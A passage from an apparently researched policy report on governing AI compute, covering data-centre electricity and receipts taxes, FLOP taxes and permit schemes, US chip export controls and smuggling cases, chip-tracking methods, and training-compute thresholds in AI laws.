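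A receipts tax also gives operators little reason to save power, although electricity is one of the costs counted in the minimum. In its *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's Data Center Tax Proposal* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen supports the tax but suggests adding a levy on energy use. It proposes adjusting the levy for operators that lower household electricity rates by at least one percent.

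Virginia and Wyden have each chosen from many options. Ramzanali lists ten possible taxes on data centres, including property and sales taxes, an emissions tax, a water fee and a tax on cloud computing, and deliberately recommends no single approach. None of the catalogue's 34 entries is a tax on training compute itself.

### Taxes and permits for compute

Bornstein and Bedi mention a tax on the FLOP a company uses. No utility meters FLOP, so the developer would have to report them. The tax office could check the report against the number of chips, their top speed, the hours they ran and the share of top speed they achieved. A cloud provider could confirm the number of chips and the hours, but the tax office would find it hard to dispute the share of top speed. A developer that reported 30 percent when the true share was 40 percent would cut its tax by a quarter. The law would also have to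 specify how to count low-precision arithmetic, since chips can do it faster than high-precision arithmetic.

The 100-day run on 20,000 chips takes about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a tax of $3 per 10^20 FLOP would raise about the same $2 million as the 3-cent electricity levy. If the developer switched to chips that used half as much electricity for the same arithmetic, its electricity levy would halve but its FLOP tax wouldn't change. A training method that needed less arithmetic would reduce both.

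An electricity tax is better suited to correcting harm to the grid than a tax on FLOP, because strain on the grid depends on how much power data centres draw. A tax on training FLOP makes sense mainly if the harm comes from the models that training produces. It would need a clear boundary between training and inference, which is hard to draw when developers use one model's answers as training data for the next. It could also leave a large amount of inference compute untaxed. Bornstein and Bedi estimate from 2025 figures that OpenAI was using around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer requests, about as much as it would soon take to train a leading model.

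They prefer a cap-and-trade system, in which a regulator gives each company an allowance, companies that need less can sell the remainder, and those that exceed their allowance pay a heavy penalty. They hope this would make efficiency profitable for academics and small companies.

Who benefits depends on how the regulator hands out the permits. With grandfathering, a company's allowance is a fraction of its past use:

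allowance = γ × past use, where γ is between 0 and 1.

A company receives many permits if it used a lot of compute before the scheme began, and a new company receives none. This would disadvantage the small companies that Bornstein and Bedi want to help.

With benchmarking, the allowance depends on current output:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the amount of compute that the regulator allows per unit of output, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favour some companies, such as those using clean power. Suppose two companies each answer a billion requests, one using 8 × 10^14 FLOP per request and the other 6 × 10^14. If the benchmark is 90 percent of their average and the assistance factor is 1, each receives permits for 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The more efficient company can sell permits for 0.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the other is short by 1.7 × 10^23,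 so buying them isn't enough. At least one company has to use less compute per request, or the less efficient one has to answer fewer requests.

Benchmarking therefore rewards efficiency but doesn't cap total compute. If both companies doubled the number of requests they answered, the regulator would issue twice as many permits. Companies might also split one long answer into several short ones to earn more permits.

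Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. The Chinese developer matched leading models at a fraction of the cost after US export rules restricted its access to chips. But greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce total use. Bornstein and Bedi also report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, while emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more.

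| Design | What it counts | Who measures it | Who pays | Rate | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tax | Electricity | Suppliers, or operators that generate their own | Holder of the utility account, or whoever runs the generator | 1.1 cents per kWh | State utility regulator |
| Salinas's bill | Electricity | Not specified | "Each data center" | 1 cent per kWh | Federal government |
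| Wyden's proposal | Receipts, or a minimum based on costs | Operators' accountants | Data centre operators | Low single-digit percentage | Federal government |
| FLOP tax | Arithmetic | Developers, with cloud companies as a partial check | Developers | None established | Tax office |
| Compute permits | Arithmetic above an allowance | Developers, with cloud companies as a partial check | Companies that exceed their allowance | Market price of permits | Regulator |

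### Meters and auditors

Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier to enforce than most AI rules. Utilities already measure electricity and water, companies know how to file returns, and tax agencies have auditors, whereas a new safety regulator would have to hire experts and develop tests. Virginia's experience partly supports this argument. The legislature borrowed its rules on audits, penalties and appeals from an existing chapter of the state tax code, and suppliers add the tax to bills they already send.

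A tax authority that has auditors may still not carry out audits, though. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax if they meet investment and job targets within five years. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that few have yet faced compliance checks because so many joined the scheme within the past five years. Job targets are harder to check than meter readings, so the Texas example is slightly less relevant to electricity taxes, but it does apply to Wyden's calculations of receipts and costs.

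Enforcement also becomes harder if the law tries to separate AI from other computing. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would deny a federal tax break to data centres that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI. Lautz and colleagues complain that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the 20 percent. To estimate the bill's revenue, they had to assume that between 35 and 70 percent of data centres would qualify.

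Virginia avoids this problem by taxing all computing. That is reasonable if the concern is the power grid, since a megawatt used to store payment records strains the grid as much as one used to run a chatbot. It is harder to justify if the aim is to make AI companies pay for lost jobs, because a bank storing its records also pays the tax.

To stop operators from avoiding the tax by generating their own power, Virginia taxes that power at the same rate, although the tax office has to rely on the operators' own reports. Sites under one megawatt are still exempt. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site could hold about 700 chips, enough to run an open-weight model for many users. Public Citizen prefers a threshold of 20 megawatts, which would exempt sites with up to about 14,000 chips. It also suggests requiring small data centres to register with the federal tax agency, so that the largest companies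 can't use the exemption to avoid the tax.

The company that pays the tax can usually pass some of the cost on to its customers. Donnellan expects complications in data centres with several tenants, where the landlord may hold the utility account and the contracts may not specify who bears a new tax. A corrective tax can still work when the cost is passed on, because higher prices encourage customers to use less. But the claim that a levy makes technology companies pay is weaker if their customers bear part of it.

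### Will data centres move?

The industry has often warned that data centres will go elsewhere if they are taxed. When Virginia's senators tried to end the sales-tax exemption for data centre equipment, the Data Center Coalition told Fortune that the tax would "effectively halt investment". State analysts also thought that a separate bill on infrastructure costs might drive some data centres away, and a former state energy director told Axios that other states were waiting to take them.

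Virginia's electricity tax is small compared with that exemption. Data centres saved about $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025 on $33.2 billion of equipment and software, or about 5.8 cents per dollar, according to self-reported figures that Donnellan cites. A 100-megawatt data centre has room for about 71,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $2.1 billion, and the exemption would save the operator about $125 million. The operator would have to pay the electricity tax for more than 14 years before it cost that much, and the tax expires after two years. An operator that built in a state without such an exemption instead of in Virginia would probably lose far more than it saved in electricity tax.

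Virginia's tax department reports that 90 percent of data centre investment would not have come without the exemption, according to The Virginian-Pilot (2026). Wyden's staff think that incentives are unnecessary because demand is strong. Both could be right, since a state tax break may affect where a company builds but not whether it builds. Threats to leave are also less persuasive when other places become less welcoming. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that other states had begun considering restrictions or moratoriums, which convinced Virginia's Senate Democrats that they could ask for more. Donnellan notes that Sweden and Norway have ended reduced electricity taxes for data centres, and that Finland planned to do the same in July 2026.

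A federal levy would remove the incentive to move between states but not the incentive to leave the country. Lautz and colleagues warn that Wyden's tax could send investment overseas because it doesn't cover foreign data centres. The staff paper leaves open how foreign data centres would be treated, but under its rule for data centres in space, they would owe the tax on services to US customers.

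Cryptocurrency mining shows how easily some kinds of computing can move or hide. Miners run specialised machines around the clock to earn new coins, and electricity is one of their largest costs. When China ordered them to stop in 2021, many sent their machines abroad, including to Kazakhstan and the United States. University of Cambridge estimates put China's share of bitcoin mining at zero that July and August, then at about a fifth in September. That many machines could hardly have returned within a month, so many had probably stayed in China while their owners hid their location. Kazakhstan began charging miners a levy on their electricity in January 2022, and temporarily cut off their grid power that month during a shortage.

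AI companies have less reason than cryptocurrency miners to move to avoid an electricity levy. At 8 cents per kWh, electricity makes up less than 4 percent of the $3 hourly rent for a GPU, so a levy of a few cents per kWh matters less to them. A 100-megawatt data centre is also harder to hide than a warehouse of mining machines. Training could move more easily than inference because no customer is waiting for a reply, and a company can choose the country for its next big training run before it builds anything.

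### Where the money goes

A corrective tax succeeds when people use less of what it taxes, but a government that depends on the revenue needs them to keep using it. Virginia's budget assumes the full $600 million each year. If data centres would otherwise use just enough electricity to reach the cap, and the tax led them to use 10 percent less, the state would have to find $60 million elsewhere.

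Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, raises the related concern that Virginia could gain a stake in seeing more data centres built, because the revenue is helping to reduce health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. The cap limits this incentive, since the state keeps no revenue above $600 million. However, early figures put Virginia well below the cap, so every new data centre still adds to the budget.

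The same governments also give companies tax breaks for building data centres. Texas lawmakers expected their exemption to cost $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period, but Texas Standard's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* reports a projection of about $3.3 billion for 2028–29. Ramzanali cites a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though this covers all their business, not only AI. Virginia's equipment exemption makes chips cheaper to buy, while its electricity tax makes them more expensive to run. A government that wanted fewer data centres could start by withdrawing the exemption.

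Limiting federal tax breaks wouldn't necessarily yield much lasting revenue. Warner's bill would stop many AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036 but reduce revenue from 2034 onwards, because companies would still claim the deductions in later years.

Faivre and Cen would use AI taxes to fund oversight, which needs auditors and technical experts whom governments struggle to afford. So far lawmakers have had other priorities for the money. Virginia puts its share into the general fund. Salinas's bill divides the proceeds equally among funds for land and water conservation, housing, hazardous waste, highways and energy technology. Wyden wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's effects on the economy, and Public Citizen includes AI safety programmes in a longer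 list of possible uses.

Oversight would need only a small part of the money. One percent of Virginia's $600 million would pay for 30 specialists at $200,000 each. But an agency that received a percentage of the levy would gain whenever data centres used more power, which would create a conflict of interest because it might need to stop a training run. A legislature could instead give the agency a fixed amount from the levy each year and spend the rest elsewhere or refund it.

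## Licences, fees and tariffs on AI chips

An electricity levy falls on every chip in a data centre, no matter who owns it. A government that wants to control who gets the chips has to act earlier, when a company sells or ships them. The United States does this mainly through export licences, and since 2025 has also tried to take a share of the revenue from some sales.

Chips are easier to control than software because few companies make them and nobody can copy them like a file. They are also bulky. A 20,000-chip cluster would fill about 2,500 servers weighing roughly 130 kilograms each, or more than 300 tonnes in total. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip performance can be measured in operations per second, which gives officials a number to write into a rule.

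### How an export licence works

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a Malaysian data-centre company. The server maker must find out whether the sale needs a licence and, if so, apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

Whether the sale needs a licence depends partly on the chip. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

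990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both. A tax on FLOP could use this method to account for low-precision arithmetic.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination and the buyer's ownership. Sales to some countries need one, including Malaysia since November 2026, and so do sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is.

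The exporter also has to look into its customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the warning signs in BIS guidance, such as an order that doesn't match the customer's stated needs or equipment that wouldn't work at the declared site. When there is a warning sign, the exporter must ask questions, and it can't avoid this duty by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.

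If BIS grants the licence, the exporter files the shipment details electronically and receives a transaction number. An auditor can later compare the licence with the invoice, the shipping papers and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

Control is much weaker after delivery. US law still applies to the chips, so the Malaysian company would break it by reselling them to a barred buyer. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies, and the Justice Department can seek extradition. But the server maker isn't responsible for the resale unless it had "knowledge" that the buyer planned it. Many chips also pass through a distributor and then one of many small resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it unfeasible to track the paperwork for every chip.

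A dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips, shows how much depends on the word "knowledge". Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that documents revealed $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, though that figure doesn't measure how many chips were diverted. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintains that the company didn't know of any diversion, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia.

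### The US rules in December 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have placed countries in tiers and extended licensing worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including its controls on the weights of some AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

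The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, although exporters must report sales to them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

BIS had already dealt with another route in May, when it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). According to the article, there may have been an 18-month gap in enforcement, though some Trump officials denied there was any gap.

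The rules for China itself depend on the chip. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licence applications to sell the H200 there case by case. One condition caps total shipments at half of what American customers receive. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

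### Selling access to the Chinese market

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there if the government received 25 percent.

Such a fee raises legal problems because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and those bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

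The tariff has probably raised little from this trade lately. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

A 25 percent fee on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, or about 21 cents an hour over four years of constant use. That might lead a company running ordinary software to settle for an older chip. A military laboratory that needed the chip would pay, just as the misuser in the earlier example would pay a dollar of tax per unit of compute. A licence requirement can exclude the laboratory however much it offers, provided that officials recognise who is applying, even if the application is in another name.

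A ban also gives smugglers more to gain than a fee does. Someone who evades the fee saves at most $7,500 per chip. If a barred buyer would pay $60,000 for a $30,000 chip, a smuggler could make up to $30,000 before costs. A government that bans sales therefore needs stronger enforcement than one that taxes them.

Charging for permission also creates a conflict of interest, as funding a regulator from a share of a levy does, because the government would collect $7,500 for every H200 it approved. Congress could reduce the temptation to approve more chips by setting the performance and volume limits in law, so that the revenue could not influence them.

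A tariff without the exemption for American data centres would be a far heavier tax than any of the electricity levies. It would add about $530 million to the cost of the 71,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, roughly as much as 60 years of Virginia's tax. Operators would have a strong reason to build abroad, where many US rules would not apply. Those that stayed would pay the tariff once for each chip, however much they used it. They would also have a reason to keep older, less efficient equipment for longer, just as stricter standards for new cars encourage drivers to keep their old ones.

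### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They had to rely on press reports and other scattered evidence. The Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year. Smuggled chips often cost more than that, so the true number may be lower, but the two estimates roughly agree.

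A total of 140,000 chips would be enough for seven clusters of 20,000. This comparison probably overstates their value for training, because chips scattered among many small buyers are much less useful than the same number in one building.

Court cases provide firmer numbers, though only for schemes that investigators discovered. In October 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the scheme involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider investigation.

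In March 2026, the Justice Department brought a much larger case, involving about $2.5 billion of servers, against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. If chips made up only half of that value and were worth $30,000 each, the servers contained more than 40,000 chips. The indictment alleges that the men used non-working replicas with copied labels to deceive inspectors after the real servers had gone to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

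The Justice and Commerce departments are still investigating whether other buyers sent chips on to China, and Commerce has restricted seven Asian firms (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). Huang himself told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). So hardly anyone now disputes that smuggling happens, but its scale could be ten times larger or smaller than a given estimate.

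### Finding the chips after delivery

Ansari points out that export controls rely on abilities they don't provide, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale. To check, inspectors can visit data centres and compare serial numbers with export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective, but they are slow and expensive. The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors should also switch the equipment on and verify their guides' identities. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now generate convincing live footage, so auditors should ask staff to do unexpected things, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

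BIS could also ask owners to send in particular chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald describe a plan that would give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would check it and send it back. The deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time.

The method works because a small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction d of a site's chips has gone and BIS asks for n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

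1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the chips were missing, 60 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The burden on honest owners would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a US supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45 percent of its AI chips each year because of faults. At a site with 10,000 chips, that rate would mean 45 replacements a year. Sixty requests would more than double that number, but they would affect fewer than one chip in a hundred.

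BIS would need to know which chips to ask for. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would also reveal inconsistencies between companies' reports. BIS has no such registry, and keeping one accurate would require resellers and foreign governments to cooperate. Consulates would also need secure storage and trained staff.

A chip can also provide evidence of its own location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so for a round trip of t seconds,

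distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 × t kilometres.

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, the chip couldn't be in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since congestion or a roundabout route can cause it, so the method needs many servers close to the data centres.

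Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, a small fraction of the value of the Megaspeed contracts. Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100. But an operator could manipulate the timing, and an intruder could take over one of the servers. The method also cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, which is when a smuggler is most likely to be moving it.

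A meter inside the chip could count how much arithmetic the chip does. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's low-level software could interfere with them. Ansari describes a proposal to build about 10,000 small security circuits into each chip, which together would take up less than 1 percent of the chip. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

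| Method | Is it available? | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Yes | Whether a shipment matches its licence | Forged papers and later resale |
| On-site inspections | Yes | Which chips are present that day | Cost and staged equipment |
| Video inspections | Yes | The same, from a distance | Faked footage |
| Random return requests | Not yet, but existing chips would do | Whether sampled chips are nearby | No registry to sample from |
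| Timed replies | Prototype; needs a software update | How far away a chip can be | No use in transit or storage |
| On-chip meters | No; needs new hardware | How much arithmetic a chip does | Years of development |

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the cheap methods widely and sending inspectors where something looks wrong. Ansari would likewise settle for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because tamper-proof hardware may be impossible to build. Both approaches require someone to act on a suspicious result, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald don't expect to be enough.

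### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make some of these checks compulsory. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted the chip.

The bill lets Commerce choose among mechanisms that include timed replies and inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections, when only random or short-notice visits would stop an owner from preparing. The objection is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations without a change to the bill.

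The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its actions also suggest that it could. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia told specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

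The bill was close to becoming law in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

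### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country, such as Malaysia. The chips stayed there, and only data crossed the border. The law firm Wiley traces this gap to 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That year, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014.

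The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as bringing the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is

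12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips.

On the same assumptions as the earlier training example, 760 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, less than a twenty-fifth of what the 20,000-chip cluster could do. That is enough for ordinary business use and perhaps for training a modest model. The rule counts data centres that work as one system together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. It also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

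The control still applies to the chip, though, and the rental itself is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the underlying statute to let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The AI Overwatch Act now has its own remote access provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, so Congress may address the issue through the defence bill.

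Either approach makes chip licensing depend on identity checks. Customs officers can see chips being shipped to China, but only a data centre's operator can find out that a customer in Singapore has a parent company in Shenzhen.

### Lost sales and Chinese chips

Chip companies object that export controls reduce their sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, while the Dutch equipment maker ASML expects to get about 20 percent of its revenue there this year. When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses less than these figures suggest, because it sells the chips that China can't buy to other customers. ASML has fewer alternatives, since only a handful of companies buy its most advanced machines. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

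Tracking could also reduce sales if foreign customers fear that the US government can watch or disable their equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. Tracking chips by timed replies reveals little more than their identity and rough location, so it should worry customers less than a meter that can stop a chip from working.

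A more serious objection is that the controls encourage China to make its own chips. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and called the controls a failure. China's government has also complained about them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its criticism of the three bills in July.

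However, China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022, and its regulators have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed the sale. Looser controls might therefore do little to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The controls have also hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. That isn't far above the central estimate of smuggled chips for 2024, and the smuggled chips were probably better. Chinese output has likely grown since.

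The MATCH Act partly answers this objection, because China can't easily replace Nvidia's chips without advanced machines to make its own. If China manages to anyway, American licences and any security hardware in American chips will matter less. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated much longer than it takes to develop and deploy on-chip meters, which would be five and a half to eight years on the estimates above.

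## How well computing power predicts danger

Officials control AI chips partly because they expect more compute to produce more dangerous models. For several years, experience supported them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and his colleagues found that language models made smaller errors in predicting text as developers used more compute to train them. The relationship was roughly

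error ∝ compute^−0.05,

so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11 percent.

Increases in training compute greatly improved what models could do. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020 and was unreliable at simple arithmetic. GPT-4, released three years later, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates and could pass a simulated bar exam. Nobody could say beforehand which abilities a larger training run would bring, but developers knew how large it would be because they had to reserve the chips. Legislators could therefore use compute to identify the models that deserved attention before anyone had trained them.

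### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group despite the compute. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, for instance because it has very many users.

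California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

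New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, and Illinois has passed a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's rules may soon change. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and in November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

These thresholds use compute only to decide whom to examine, so the burden of including a harmless model is fairly small. The 20,000-chip training run from earlier would pass the EU's threshold after about 15 days, but would finish its 100 days at 7 × 10^25 FLOP, still below California's. If the European tests found nothing alarming, the developer would have lost some time and money. Missing a dangerous model would be worse, because people outside the company might never examine it. A tax on FLOP has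 no second stage, so any error in the link between compute and danger would also make the tax bill wrong.

A government can also set different thresholds for different kinds of models. The Biden administration's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

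### Leading models below the threshold

Kaplan later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic and published evidence against relying on training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

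If any of Anthropic's models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the company is still a frontier developer under California's law, but it doesn't have to publish the required report for those models. A new company that built equally capable models, each with less than 10^26 FLOP, would have no obligations under the law. This could become common. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

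Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. In October, a draft federal bill with that threshold was circulating in Congress, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Anthropic had written it. He complained that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he later said 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

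Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison because the gap is less than tenfold for many of the year's Claude models. But Sacks has a point about small companies. Under the earlier assumptions, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour and rents for $3. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $208 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

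### The same capability for less compute

Developers need less compute each year because they find better ways to train. To measure this, researchers have to compare models from different years, which have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope s, which reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

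1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about half. Researchers can then look for models with the same capability and see how much compute each one took. Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold a year. After t years at that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take

10^26 ÷ 6^t.

A training run that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over 15 months. In two years, it would take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and at today's rental price it would cost about $6 million instead of $208 million. The 760 chips at which the new US rule on remote access starts to apply could then finish it in about 106 days.

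The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. With a threefold improvement each year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, just above the EU's threshold. With a tenfold improvement, it would take 10^24. The sixfold figure is also an average over general tests, and the computing power needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or slower. Small developers will benefit only if they learn the new methods, which leading companies try to keep secret.

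### Gains outside the training total

A model can also become more capable after its developer has counted the computing power used to train it. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort these improvements by source: more computing power when the model is used, better systems built around it, and access to restricted data or equipment.

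Computing at the time of use helps because a model can reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a working software exploit in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

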